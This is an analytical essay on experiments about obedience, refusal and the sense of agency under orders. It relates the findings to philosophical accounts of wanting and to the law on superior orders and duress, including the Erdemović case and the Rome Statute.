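When the team moved the task into an MRI scanner, pilot participants never refused. They later said they had not dared to disobey in a hospital experiment. In the study that followed, *When the brain says "No!"*, the researchers therefore told agents that they did not have to follow the instructions and that the decision was ultimately theirs.

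This permission to refuse makes refusal easier to study but changes its meaning, because people who were told they may refuse defy less authority when they do. Similar permission made no clear difference in the 2022 study, so it may matter less than expected. The victim was also a confederate, and the agent did not know that the shocks were too weak to hurt.

Each of the 56 agents analysed in each part received 80 orders to shock and 40 orders not to. They judged delays first and then pain, or the reverse. About three quarters refused at least a tenth of the orders to shock, and 14 refused more than 90%. Another five gave shocks on more than 80% of the trials where they were ordered not to. Agents who gave shocks against orders more often gave more weight to earning money and relieving boredom.

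Most people kept to one strategy throughout, so the study is better evidence of which people refuse than of what makes someone start refusing. Moral reasons again correlated with refusal (r = 0.47 and 0.48 in the two parts), but how responsible people felt did not.

The angular gyrus, towards the back of the brain, was more active when agents obeyed an order to give a shock than when they refused. No brain area was more active when they refused. The more often agents refused, the more active several areas in the middle of the frontal lobe were when they obeyed, compared with when they refused. The strongest of these correlations was 0.65.

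The researchers suggest that this activity may reflect conflict between the agent's own view and the experimenter's, and that it may help people resist. But it could also come from making a choice that is rare for that person, such as obeying when they nearly always refuse or refusing when they nearly always obey. If rare choices require more control, the correlation would appear even if the activity did nothing to produce refusal.

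When obeying orders, frequent refusers also showed a larger difference between shocks and no shocks in the activity of brain areas that respond to other people's pain. To test whether this response leads to refusal, the researchers compared shocks that came before a refusal with shocks that came before another obeyed order. They found no difference, but they had few trials to compare.

### Officer cadets

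*Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compares those civilians with 53 officer cadets from Belgium's Royal Military Academy, who did the same task. The cadets refused somewhat less often (p = 0.04). Six cadets refused more than 90% of orders to shock, compared with 14 civilians, and no cadet regularly gave shocks against orders.

The payments complicate this comparison. Cadets could not earn extra money during working hours, so their earnings went to an organisation of their choice. A cadet could tell himself that each shock supported a good cause, which might make him more willing to obey. He also would not profit personally from giving shocks against orders. The orders themselves came from an experimenter in a hospital, so they lacked the legal force of a military command.

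The more often cadets refused, the worse they felt about giving shocks (r = 0.47 and 0.59 in the two parts) and the more weight they gave to moral reasons (r = 0.62 and 0.55). Cadets who refused more also felt somewhat more responsible (r = 0.29 and 0.31), though the Bayes factors of 2.32 and 0.79 were inconclusive.

### Binding on refused trials

If people feel less authorship under orders because someone else has made the decision, refusing might restore that feeling. An agent who presses "no shock" after an order to shock has made her own decision. Her interval estimates should then be shorter when she refuses than when she obeys.

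The combined data from civilians and cadets showed the opposite, with estimates about 46 milliseconds longer when agents disobeyed than when they obeyed. In z-scores, which express each estimate relative to the participant's own average, the means were 0.16 when agents disobeyed and −0.06 when they obeyed. The ordinary test gave p < 0.001, but the Bayes factor was only 1.87, so the evidence for a difference was weak.

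These averages also combine refusals to shock with shocks given against orders. The civilians' error scores (the average estimate minus the true delay), reported separately in 2024, show why this matters.

| Order | What the agent did | Error (ms) | 95% margin (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | Obeyed | −60.71 | ±30.65 |
| Shock | Refused | −57.39 | ±35.98 |
| No shock | Obeyed | −42.70 | ±33.44 |
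| No shock | Gave a shock | +24.39 | ±77.53 |

After an order to shock, civilians gave nearly the same time estimates whether they obeyed or refused. Their average estimate for shocks given against orders was long, but it is very uncertain because most agents gave few such shocks. Some of these shocks may have been accidental, since the two buttons swapped places at random. The combined result of 2025 includes these civilians, so part of it may have little to do with sparing the victim.

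The cadets' results are harder to dismiss, because cadets rarely gave shocks against orders. Their z-scores for disobedience were higher than the civilians' (p = 0.01). The researchers conclude that cadets feel less agency when they refuse for the victim's sake, perhaps because military training makes refusal less natural. However, the test behind this conclusion combined refusals to shock with shocks given against orders, and the Bayes factor of 0.33 leans against a difference between the groups in the effect of disobeying.

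Effort could also lengthen the estimates. The 2024 article cites evidence that binding weakens when a task is mentally demanding, and resisting an order may take more effort than following it. That could hide any increase in the sense of agency from making one's own decision. Alternatively, refusing may bring no such increase, because the person is still responding to the experimenter's order.

One result seems to point the other way. Cadets who refused more often had lower z-scores (r = −0.43), which the researchers interpret as a stronger sense of agency. But z-scoring sets each cadet's average across all trials to zero, so the scores cannot show whether one cadet gave shorter estimates overall than another. The correlation must depend on which trials went into each cadet's average or how those trials were weighted. The error scores, which do not have this problem, gave a weaker correlation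 (r = −0.29) with an inconclusive Bayes factor of 1.70.

Neither study supports the idea that refusing an order restores the sense of agency, at least as measured by interval estimates. Those estimates may also be a poor measure of agency in this task. Asking agents to rate their control after each trial would help test this. If the ratings rose when agents refused but the interval estimates did not shorten, that would cast doubt on the estimates.

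### Which predictors recur

The table shows whether each measure was associated with more frequent refusal. The 2025 column covers only the cadets because the civilians they were compared with came from the 2024 study.

| Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Planned or exploratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on moral reasons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Exploratory |
| Stronger brain response to the victim's pain | Not measured | Yes | Yes | Yes | Planned in 2022 and 2024 |
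| Less interest in money | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Exploratory |
| Feeling worse about the victim or the shocks | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Exploratory |
| Greater felt responsibility | Yes | Yes | No | Weak | Planned in 2022 |
| Shorter interval estimates | Not measured | No | No | Unclear | Planned in 2022, exploratory in 2024 |

Moral reasons come up most consistently, but they explain refusal the least, because people gave them after the session, when they already knew how often they had refused. Someone who has refused 60 orders to hurt a stranger may call her decision moral, whatever prompted the first refusal.

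The brain response to pain has the strongest support, because the researchers predicted it and found it with both EEG and fMRI. The results for felt responsibility are mixed. Deference to authority was associated with less refusal in the 2021 and 2022 studies, but the model that best explained refusal in the 2024 study did not include it. Caspar worked on all four studies, so an independent group still needs to confirm the recurring results.

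### From prediction to cause and to real life

People who feel responsible may be more likely to refuse, but refusing may also make them feel responsible. Participants rated their responsibility for the whole task at the end, so their behaviour could have influenced the rating. An agent who had refused most orders had made most of the decisions herself, so she had good reason to claim more responsibility. The 2022 article also mentions the possibility that people who gave many shocks later played down their responsibility to protect their self-image.

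To find out whether feeling responsible leads agents to refuse, researchers would have to measure that feeling before agents can refuse, or manipulate it. For example, they could tell a random half of the agents that they will have to explain every shock to the victim afterwards. If those agents felt more responsible and refused more often, responsibility would be a plausible cause, but fear of an awkward conversation could have the same effect. The researchers would therefore need a third group who had to meet the victim without discussing the shocks.

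Even a factor proven to cause refusal in the laboratory might have little influence elsewhere. By refusing, an agent in these experiments stood to lose at most five cents and the experimenter's approval, whereas a soldier or civilian who refuses to kill may risk prison or death. People who refuse when they have little to lose may not be the ones who would refuse at that risk.

Caspar regards the low refusal rate in Rwanda as some evidence that the task reflects real-life obedience, because historians have named deference to authority as a factor in the genocide. The 2022 article is more cautious, noting that the students probably do not represent the people who committed the genocide, that economic conditions and dehumanisation also mattered, and that obedience in the task does not imply a causal link with the killings. None of the students had been born at the time of the genocide, so their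 refusal rate cannot show whether the task predicts what people do when someone orders them to kill.

A better test would use people whose conduct outside the laboratory is already known. In 2021, Caspar proposed testing people who had saved lives during genocides. If they refused orders more often than others who had faced similar dangers, refusal in the task would at least be related to conduct outside the laboratory. This wouldn't show whether a lasting disposition had led them to rescue others, because rescuing someone could itself have changed how they respond to orders.

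## Whether an outcome that feels less one's own was not wanted

Someone who refuses an order to hurt another person gives some evidence that she did not want that person hurt. Most participants obeyed, and it is harder to tell what they wanted. It is tempting to infer this from their sense of agency. If a woman who shocks a stranger on orders hardly feels like the author of the shock, perhaps she never wanted it. The argument runs as follows:

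1. Outcomes that people bring about on orders feel less their own than outcomes they choose freely.
2. When people want an outcome and bring it about, it feels their own.
3. So people do not want the outcomes they bring about on orders.

An outcome can feel less one's own and still feel one's own, so the weaker feeling does not show that the outcome was unwanted. In the second experiment of 2016, agents rated their responsibility under orders at 35% on average. The argument works only if outcomes feel more one's own the more one wants them, and if orders weaken that feeling only by making people want the outcome less. Even then, the conclusion is only that people want ordered outcomes less than chosen ones.

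The claim that ordered outcomes feel less one's own is also less secure than it looks. Responsibility ratings fall reliably under orders, but interval estimates do not always lengthen, and when they do, the cause may be something other than reduced agency. The estimates also concern the delay before a tone that nobody had any reason to want, whereas the conclusion concerns the victim's pain or loss. Even if orders do make a shock feel less like one's own doing, whether the person wanted it depends on what wanting involves.

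### Wanting something as a means

A patient who asks a dentist to drill her tooth wants the drilling, but only as a means of keeping the tooth. An agent could want the victim to get a shock for its own sake, perhaps out of revenge. More probably, she wants it as a means of earning five pence or pleasing the experimenter. The pain may not even be a means, if a painless shock would have earned her the same money and approval. She may therefore have different attitudes to the coin, the shock and the pain, even though one keypress produces all three.

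The philosopher Donald Davidson made a similar point about actions in 1963. In his example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a prowler outside. The man has performed one action, intending to turn on the light but not to alert anyone. The university handout *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"* explains that Davidson thought a reason for acting consists of a "pro-attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that the action is of that kind. He also thought this combination causes the action. Pro-attitudes include desires and urges, but also moral views, social conventions and personal goals. A student's view that participants ought to do what an experimenter asks would count as a pro-attitude.

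On this account, an agent who deliberately presses F on orders must have some pro-attitude that explains why she does it, even if it is only towards doing as she is told. If "not wanted" means that she had no pro-attitude towards anything she was doing, the conclusion is false for every deliberate keypress. If it means that she did not want the shock for its own sake, the conclusion may well be true. But the same is probably true of most shocks that agents chose freely, since those also earned five pence. Not wanting the shock for its own sake therefore cannot explain why ordered shocks feel less one's own than chosen ones.

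The same distinction explains how someone can want a result and still feel distant from it. Caspar and colleagues note that doctors and soldiers learn to distance themselves emotionally from distasteful but necessary parts of their work. A surgeon may feel detached from the cutting when she amputates a leg, but she still wants to remove it because she wants the patient to live.

### Desires people do not identify with

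In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished between having a desire and wanting that desire to move one to act. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, a short teaching handout by Sider, defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing her action, and a second-order volition as her wanting a particular desire to be her will. Frankfurt's best-known example is the unwilling addict, who wants a drug but also wants not to take it, and wants the desire not to take it to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug, he can say that a force other than his own moved him, although his own craving did.

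Frankfurt thought that people can notice such a conflict. *Frankfurt's Theory* quotes him as saying that someone whose will does not fit her second-order volitions "feels its lack", meaning the lack of free will. An agent who badly wants the experimenter's approval but wishes she did not care about it would be in a similar position. She might feel estranged from the shock because she rejects her desire for approval, so her estrangement would not be evidence that she lacked that desire.

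If the sense of agency weakens in this kind of conflict, researchers might find weak binding in people who act on very strong urges. *A Psychophysical Window onto the Subjective Experience of Compulsion* proposes using intentional binding to study how people experience compulsive acts. If people who wash their hands compulsively showed weak binding between turning on the tap and hearing the water, that would not mean they had no urge to wash.

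Obedience can also involve little inner conflict. Brigaglia (2026), in *Obedience and control*, contrasts Milgram's volunteers, who forced themselves to do what they would apparently have been glad to avoid, with people who embrace obedience. One is the ascetic who obeys to detach himself from his own will. Another is the idealised samurai, whose absolute obedience to his lord is the highest form of self-control. Both might truthfully say that the decision was not theirs, but they want to obey and approve of wanting to.

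### Orders that match the agent's own choices

In the 2016 study, binding fell about as much when agents were ordered to spare the victim as when they were ordered to harm her. If weaker binding meant that agents did not want the ordered outcome, they must have wanted neither to harm the victim nor to spare her, though every trial had to end in one or the other. An agent might want neither if she wished she had never signed up, but this is hard to believe of someone who always spared the victim when she could choose, as at least one agent in the second experiment did.

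At least one agent in the shock version of the first experiment gave shocks on all 60 free trials, earning £3. The experimenter then ordered her to give 30 shocks and withhold 30. For each ordered shock, she did the same thing as before and earned the same five pence. Her wish for the money need not have changed, although the shocks may have felt less like her own doing because someone else had decided on them. Her wish could have changed if she resented the orders enough to lose interest in the money.

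These two kinds of agent offer a good test of whether weak binding means that an agent did not want the outcome. If it does, the woman who always gave shocks should have given longer estimates when ordered to spare the victim, but not when ordered to shock her. The woman who never gave shocks should have shown the reverse. However, the main 2016 analysis probably left such agents out.

The analysis that compared the number of harms each agent chose with the number ordered does not settle the question either. An agent who chose 60 shocks was 30 above the number ordered, and one who chose 6 was 24 below it. If a mismatch in either direction lengthened the estimates, a test for a straight-line relationship could miss the effect. A better analysis would subtract each agent's average estimate after orders to spare from her average after orders to shock. If weak binding reflects not wanting the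 outcome, this difference should be positive in agents who had freely chosen few shocks and negative in those who had chosen many.

Group averages are rougher evidence. In the shock version of the first experiment, agents freely gave about as many shocks as they later gave on orders. Agents in the second experiment freely gave about 19, so orders made them give around 11 more than they had chosen to. If longer estimates reflected unwanted shocks, orders should have had a clearly larger effect in the second experiment, but the effect was about the same size in both.

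The questionnaires agents filled in before the first experiment also suggest that orders and attitudes to the outcome influence the estimates separately. The more empathy agents reported, the more their estimates lengthened on trials with harm compared with trials without it. These agents presumably wanted the harm least, so the result supports some link between binding and wanting. But the additional lengthening under orders was less closely related to empathy. These correlations were exploratory, and the link with empathy needs to be replicated.

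### Hypnosis and an involuntary feeling

Some people show weak binding for outcomes they presumably wanted. The commanders in the 2018 study are an imperfect example, because somebody else pressed the key. A clearer case would be someone who presses the key herself, when she chooses, and feels less agency only because of what she believes about the movement.

Lush, Caspar and colleagues (2017), in *The Power of Suggestion*, came close to this using hypnosis. They recruited 18 people who scored highly on a test of hypnotisability and 14 with medium scores. The experimenter told participants under hypnosis that their finger would move onto a key involuntarily in any block of trials that followed a handclap. The experimenter then brought them out of hypnosis, and they did a version of the clock task, with a tone 250 milliseconds after each keypress. In the passive condition, the experimenter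 pulled the participant's finger down with a loop of fabric.

After each block, participants rated how involuntary their movements had felt, from 0 (completely voluntary) to 5 (completely involuntary). The table also shows how far the perceived time of the tone shifted towards the keypress.

| Group | Condition | Involuntariness (0 to 5) | Shift of the tone (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High hypnotisability (10) | Voluntary | 0.7 | 131 |
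| | After the suggestion | 3.3 | 69 |
| | Passive | 5.0 | 51 |
| Medium hypnotisability (14) | Voluntary | 0.3 | 120 |
| | After the suggestion | 0.4 | 118 |
| | Passive | 4.9 | 84 |

In the highly hypnotisable group, the suggestion roughly halved the shift in the tone's perceived time (p = 0.009, Bayes factor 14.7). It had no effect in the other group, whose members did not feel their movements were involuntary. Across both groups, the shift shrank by about 19 milliseconds for each additional point of involuntariness after the suggestion (p = 0.025). The data were too imprecise to show whether the suggestion also affected the perceived time of the keypress.

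The main comparison included only ten people. Lush and colleagues started with 18 but excluded seven for rating at least one block after the suggestion as completely voluntary, and one more for erratic timing. All 18 had scored in the top 11% of the 266 people tested, so the result may not apply to others.

Participants pressed the key when they wished in both the voluntary and the suggestion conditions. The tone was equally unimportant to them in both, and they received the same £18 or course credit for completing the task. Nobody asked them what they wanted, but they had no reason to want the tone less after the suggestion. Their binding seems to have weakened because they experienced a deliberate movement as involuntary.

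That interpretation depends on how hypnosis works. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* describes the cold control theory, which holds that a hypnotised person acts intentionally but has a mistaken awareness of her intention. A rival theory holds that she loses some control over her behaviour. If the rival theory is right, weaker binding may reflect a real change in what produced the movement. The review favours cold control and argues that the rival theory conflicts with a large body of evidence.

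### Losing money after the keypress

The strongest evidence that binding depends on wanting the outcome comes from a gambling experiment. In *It's Not My Fault*, Takahata, Takahashi and colleagues (2012) first taught participants that one tone meant winning 500 yen, another meant losing 500 yen and a third meant no change. Participants then played a slot machine on a screen that also showed a clock face. They pressed a key when they liked and heard one of the tones 250 milliseconds later. They reported when the keypress or the tone had occurred, and then saw how much they had won or lost. The analysis included 22 people.

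Binding was weaker when the tone signalled a loss than when it signalled a gain (p < 0.001) or no change (p = 0.003). People don't want to lose 500 yen, so this fits the idea that unwanted outcomes feel less one's own. But binding was no stronger for gains than for no change (p = 0.687), although participants presumably wanted the gains more. It may be that losing weakens binding but wanting an outcome does not strengthen it.

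The timing of the effect is a larger problem for the argument. The tones came in random order, so participants could not know when they pressed the key whether they would win or lose. They pressed it for the same reasons each time. Yet they judged even the keypress to have happened closer to the tone after a gain than after a loss. Binding therefore depends partly on what people learn after acting, so it cannot simply be a measure of the wish that made them act.

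An agent who gives a shock for five pence may regret it when she sees the victim's hand twitch. If she then judges the delay to be longer, her estimate may reflect that regret, even though she wanted the shock when she pressed the key. The slot-machine result may also be partly due to attention, because participants had become slower during training to respond to the tone that meant a loss. That tone may therefore have affected their attention as well as their feelings about the outcome.

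### When an order displaces a person's own reasons

A better version of the argument concerns why people act, not everything they want. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, people have many reasons for acting as they did, but only one is the reason they acted. Davidson thought that only causation could explain the difference between having a reason and acting on it. An agent may want five pence and know that pressing F will earn it, but press F only because the experimenter told her to. Her wish for the money would then have played no part in causing the shock.

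The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers an account of how orders could have this effect. In *Practical Reason and Norms*, he describes "exclusionary" reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one of his examples, a commanding officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van. A friend argues that the soldier should disobey. The soldier accepts that the friend may be right but thinks it is not for him to act on such arguments. Similarly, an agent who treats an order as exclusionary leaves her sympathy for the victim and her wish for money out of her decision instead of weighing them against the order.

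Suppose people feel that an outcome is their own partly because they chose the action from their own motives. Their sense of agency should then weaken when they set those motives aside to follow an order. On this view, a weak sense of agency would be evidence that the agent who gave the shock was not acting on her own wish to give it or to get the money. This would explain why people rate their responsibility lower even when the order matches what they would have chosen.

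However, setting a wish aside does not remove it, so the agent may still want the money. She may also have decided for herself that she ought to follow the experimenter's orders, perhaps because she values the research. Brigaglia distinguishes between voluntary control, which people use to carry out an order, and deliberative control, which they use to decide what to do by judging the reasons for and against it. Someone may give up deliberative control because she wants to.

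Other experiments also give little support to the idea that binding weakens because people set their motives aside. Neutral instructions have lengthened interval estimates too, although participants had few motives to set aside. Civilians in the scanner gave almost the same estimates when they refused an order to give a shock as when they obeyed one, although refusing meant acting on their own reasons.

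A longer estimate from one person would be weak evidence that she had set her own motives aside, even if nothing else lengthened estimates on average. Suppose that agents who set their motives aside give estimates 67 milliseconds longer on average, the difference found in the first experiment of 2016, and that other agents show no average change. The statistics from that experiment imply that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 101 milliseconds. If changes in both groups are normally distributed with this spread, an increase of 67 milliseconds is only 1.24 times as likely in an agent who set her motives aside as in one who did not. It would raise a 50% probability that she had done so to 55%, and an increase of 134 milliseconds would raise it to 66%.

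### Measuring what people want

Researchers can study wanting more directly by changing what agents can choose. The simplest evidence is how often agents harm the victim when they choose freely, but such a choice can have several motives, such as money, fairness or revenge for earlier shocks. Free choices also show only what an agent wanted before the order, which may differ from what she wanted while obeying it.

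Letting agents pay to cancel an order would help with the second problem. Suppose an agent earns 5 pence per shock, would give up 12 pence to spare the victim the pain, and would give up 20 pence to avoid disobeying. When free to choose, she spares the victim, since 5 is less than 12. Under orders she gives the shock, since 5 + 20 is more than 12. If she could cancel the order and forgo the 5 pence, she should be willing to pay up to 12 − 5 = 7 pence to do so, because she does not want to give the shock even though she prefers it to disobeying.

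Another agent might value the victim's comfort at only 2 pence. She gives the shock with or without an order, and would pay nothing to cancel it. Both agents obey, and both might feel less responsible than if they had chosen freely, but only the offer to cancel shows that they want different things.

To encourage honest answers, the experimenters could ask each agent for the most she would pay to cancel the order, then draw a price at random. If the drawn price was no higher than her answer, she would pay it and the order would be cancelled. Otherwise, the order would stand. Understating what cancellation was worth to her would not lower the price. The experimenters would need to present the offer as part of the task, so that accepting it did not feel like disobedience.

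Researchers could also lift the orders without warning partway through a block to see what agents do next. An agent who wanted only to obey would have no further reason to give shocks, while one who wanted the money would carry on. The 2016 experiments cannot show this, because free choice always came before orders. In the online replication from Utrecht, people who chose freely after a block of orders took money less than half as often as people who chose freely first. This suggests that many in the first group did not much want to take the money, although some may have been reacting against the orders. Yet orders lengthened both groups' estimates by a similar amount.

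The most useful experiment would combine the offer to cancel with interval estimates and ratings of control after each trial. If the agents willing to pay the most to cancel orders to shock also showed the largest loss in sense of agency when following those orders, the loss would be some evidence of what they wanted. It would be little or no evidence if agents who would pay nothing showed an equally large loss.

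## Reduced sense of agency and the defence of superior orders

Courts do not usually have to decide whether a defendant wanted the harm he caused. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, someone intends a consequence if he means to cause it or knows that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. A soldier who kills a prisoner on orders can meet that definition even if he badly wanted the order to be cancelled. Whether a weaker sense of agency should count in his favour is a separate question, and the answer depends on what the law excuses and why.

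### When an order excuses

The Allies ruled out the defence of superior orders in the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal. Article 8, which Legal Tools reproduces, provides that acting on an order does not free a defendant from responsibility, but that the judges may reduce his punishment if justice requires it. According to the extract from their judgment on the history website PHDN, the judges added that the test was whether the defendant had been able to make a moral choice, not whether he had received an order.

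The Rome Statute is slightly more lenient. Under Article 33, an order excuses a defendant only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence is mainly relevant to war crimes. The Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium* describes the article as a contested compromise, because some negotiators held that an order should never in itself excuse an international crime.

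The Italian criminal lawyer Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, stresses that such an order can excuse the soldier but cannot make his act lawful. Otherwise, a woman who killed a soldier who was trying to rape her on orders would have been resisting a lawful act and could be convicted of murder. He also quotes the test for manifest unlawfulness that the court's judges applied in 2024, which is whether the unlawfulness would be obvious to a reasonable person in the circumstances. Under such a test, an order to use prisoners of war to build fortifications was not manifestly unlawful, as an American tribunal at Nuremberg accepted in 1948 that the law on this was unclear.

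### The Erdemović case

People often confuse superior orders with duress, a defence based on threats. The case of Dražen Erdemović, a soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, helps to distinguish them. ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997), the appeal judgment of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, describes how his unit was ordered to shoot busloads of unarmed Muslim men and boys at a farm near Pilica in July 1995, after the fall of Srebrenica. The unit killed about 1,200 people in five hours, and Erdemović, who was 23, believed he had killed about 70 of them. He said that he refused at first, and that his superiors told him to hand over his rifle and line up with the victims.

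He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, and the trial judges sentenced him to ten years in prison. They gave him credit for his youth, low rank, remorse and cooperation, but not for the threat, because no independent evidence supported his account of it. On appeal, the judges decided by three votes to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier charged with killing innocent people. They also found that he had not understood the consequences of his guilty plea, and sent the case to new trial judges so that he could plead again.

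The presiding judge, Antonio Cassese, was in the minority on duress. In *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese* (1997), he argued that a soldier must refuse a manifestly unlawful order, and can plead duress only if he refuses and his superior then threatens his life or safety. The order itself is then legally irrelevant. The threat must be immediate, the soldier must have no other adequate way to avert it, and he must not have brought the situation on himself, for example by joining a unit he knew was set up to commit such crimes. His crime must also not be out of proportion to the threatened harm. Killing usually fails this last condition, but Cassese thought it might not if the victims were certain to die anyway, since the soldier would then die by refusing and save nobody.

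By his own account, Erdemović also refused a lieutenant colonel's order, given after the shootings at the farm, to help kill about 500 men held in a public building in Pilica. Three comrades backed his refusal and he did not take part, so the order alone was evidently not enough to make him kill.

The Rome Statute, adopted the following year, keeps the two defences apart and does not exclude killing from duress.

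| | Superior orders (Article 33) | Duress (Article 31(1)(d)) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the pressure | A legal duty to obey a government or superior | A threat of imminent death or of serious bodily harm, from anyone or from circumstances |
| Knowledge that the act is unlawful | Rules out the defence | Does not rule out the defence |
| Harm done compared with harm avoided | No such condition | The defendant must not intend to cause the greater harm |
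| Crimes excluded | Genocide and crimes against humanity | None |

Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity, so he could not have relied on Article 33 even if he had believed the order was lawful. He might have relied on Article 31.

### The act, and what the defendant knew

In *Milgram Revisited*, an article for *Discover* (Smith, 2016), Patrick Haggard argues that laws "need to align with the realities of human cognitive capacity and human experience". For example, he says, the law holds people responsible for voluntary acts but not for a sneeze or a muscle spasm. If acting on orders felt like having someone else move one's finger, it might seem involuntary, like a spasm.

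A spasm excuses a person because they do not control the movement, however it feels. Agents in the coercion experiments chose when to press and pressed the key that matched the order. The hypnosis experiment suggests that people can control a movement without feeling that they do, since participants apparently pressed a key on purpose and felt that the movement was involuntary. If the feeling were enough for an excuse, the law would have to excuse anyone who could sincerely report it.

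The findings do not affect knowledge and intent either. In the 2016 experiments, agents knew which key would harm the victim. Someone who judges a delay to be 437 milliseconds rather than 370 still knows that her keypress caused what followed.

An order can change what a person knows. Vallini imagines a pilot who bombs a site that his superior has told him is a weapons depot. Only civilians live there, but the pilot has no way to tell. He lacks intent because he is mistaken about the facts, whatever his sense of agency. He might feel entirely responsible for the explosion and still have a defence.

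More often, an order leads a subordinate to believe that his act is allowed. Article 33 sometimes excuses this mistake, but the coercion experiments did not study it. The shocks were lawful, both women had consented to them, and the experimenter had no legal authority over either. To study it, researchers would have to ask whether people judge an act more acceptable after someone orders it. Even then, the test for manifest unlawfulness depends on what a reasonable person would have recognised, not on how the act felt to the defendant.

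### Capacity for control

The Rome Statute also excuses someone whose mental disease or defect "destroys" his capacity to understand what he is doing or to control it. Erdemović's lawyers made a related argument on appeal, claiming that the order had affected his will so strongly that he "objectively lost control over his behaviour". The laboratory evidence does not support such a strong claim about orders in general. Many agents refused in experiments designed to make refusal easier, and those who obeyed still followed detailed instructions correctly.

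Brigaglia suggests a weaker and more plausible claim, that people who do not fully recognise an action as under their control may find it harder to check that action against their own values and stop it. He thinks Caspar and colleagues imply something like this without saying which form of control they mean. If he is right, a weaker sense of agency would partly explain why people obey, and would therefore be relevant to what the law can fairly expect of them. However, the refusal studies found no clear sign that agents with shorter interval estimates were more likely to refuse. Brigaglia also points out that something can be harder to do without being impossible or unreasonable to demand.

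Vallini argues that Article 33 exists partly because armies train soldiers to obey at once and give them little time or authority to question orders. He calls the result "instinctive obedience" and distinguishes it from giving in to a threat. This is where the law comes closest to the experiments, but the agents in them were not obeying by reflex. In the 2016 brain-recording experiment, they had to wait at least two seconds before each keypress, and orders still lengthened their estimates.

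Courts can also go badly wrong when they rely on a habit of obedience. Vallini quotes a 1948 judgment from the trial of Herbert Kappler, a German officer, for the massacre at the Ardeatine Caves. The military court in Rome reasoned that Kappler's training in prompt obedience and the moral force of an order from Hitler had reduced his freedom of judgement, so it could not be certain that he had knowingly obeyed an unlawful order. Vallini rejects this reasoning because the massacre was so plainly criminal. Article 33 avoids this error by allowing the defence only if the order was not manifestly unlawful. A soldier who carries out a plainly criminal order therefore has no defence under the article, even if he obeyed out of habit and never realised it was unlawful.

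### Threats

Nobody threatened the participants in the coercion experiments, and a court would not recognise the loss of a few pence or of the experimenter's approval as duress. Brigaglia uses "obedience" for the condition that Caspar and colleagues call "coercion", and notes that they acknowledged in 2020 that their usage was unusual. A lawyer who read only the title of the 2016 article could easily think it studied people acting under threat.

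No one knows how an experiment with real threats would turn out, and no ethics committee would allow threats severe enough to matter. In any case, the defence of duress does not depend on a weak sense of agency. A man with a gun to his head may think hard, decide to shoot a prisoner and feel fully that the death was his doing. He could still be excused because the alternative was his own death.

### Mitigation of sentence

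The findings are most likely to be useful in sentencing, where judges have more freedom. The experiments give judges a reason not to assume that a defendant who says he did not feel responsible is inventing an excuse, and not to treat the statement alone as proof that he feels no remorse.

Believing a defendant's account of how he experienced pressure is not in itself a reason to punish him less. Courts have reduced sentences because of the pressure itself rather than how the defendant experienced it. Cassese describes the case of Jepsen, a Danish concentration camp guard who shot six prisoners and claimed that a German had forced him to at gunpoint. A British military court was unsure whether he had acted under compulsion, and sentenced him to life imprisonment instead of death.

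Judges also risk counting the same thing twice. Suppose a judge lowers a sentence from twelve years to ten because the soldier was acting on orders. Evidence that orders generally weaken the sense of agency does not justify taking off another year, because that effect tends to come with any order. A further reduction would require evidence that the order affected this soldier more than most.

### One defendant

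Such evidence would be very hard to get. Lawfare notes that Milgram's theory explained obedience by the situation and so could not explain why some people in the same situation refused. A court faces a similar difficulty when several soldiers hear the same order and only some carry it out, because an average effect of orders does not distinguish one soldier from another.

No one can measure a defendant's sense of agency at the time of the crime. Psychiatrists and psychologists examined Erdemović about a year after the massacre, and the trial judges concluded that the reports could not establish his mental state when he fired. An interval estimate from a laboratory years later would be even weaker evidence, because individual estimates vary so much and he would be following an order to press a key, not to shoot people.

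Erdemović's lawyers also asked the appeal judges to hear a professor of ethics on whether an ordinary soldier can make a moral choice when a superior orders a crime. The ICTY refused, partly because the evidence was not relevant to the appeal and partly because the lawyers should have raised it earlier. General evidence about obedience could still correct a judge's mistaken belief about how people behave under orders, though it could not show what happened to Erdemović.

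### What the researchers claim

The researchers claim less than some headlines suggest. Haggard told Smith that science can clarify how minds work, but society has to choose its rules through the law. Caspar and colleagues wrote that society needs protection from harm whether or not the perpetrators experienced agency.

According to Costandi (2016), in *Neuro Milgram*, the researchers think the law should pay less attention to people who obey orders and more to those who give them. The law already covers both. Under the Rome Statute, someone who orders a crime is criminally responsible for it, and so is a military commander who should have known what his forces were doing and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. There is still a practical case for the proposal, because international courts can try few people, and Vallini warns that concentrating on the lowest ranks would make them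 scapegoats.

That case does not depend on a feeling of authorship, and it would be weaker if it did. Commanders in the laboratory also showed weak binding, so if weak binding reduced a soldier's responsibility, it should also reduce the responsibility of the officer who gave the order.

In her book, Caspar insists that explaining how people commit atrocities "does not offer an excuse or an escape door". The Lawfare reviewer expects some readers to object that people whose behaviour neuroscience can explain may be controlled by unconscious brain activity. But free choices also depend on brain activity. If a neural explanation were enough to excuse someone, it would excuse the agent who gave 60 shocks by choice as well as the one who gave 30 on orders. Caspar's position is therefore consistent if an excuse requires something more specific, such as ignorance, incapacity or a threat.

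### Responsible obedience

Brigaglia agrees that the experiments are no reason to rewrite the rules of criminal liability. He allows that they might one day help, alongside other clues, to identify cases in which a person's control was badly impaired. He sees more promise in using them to design training for what he calls responsible obedience.

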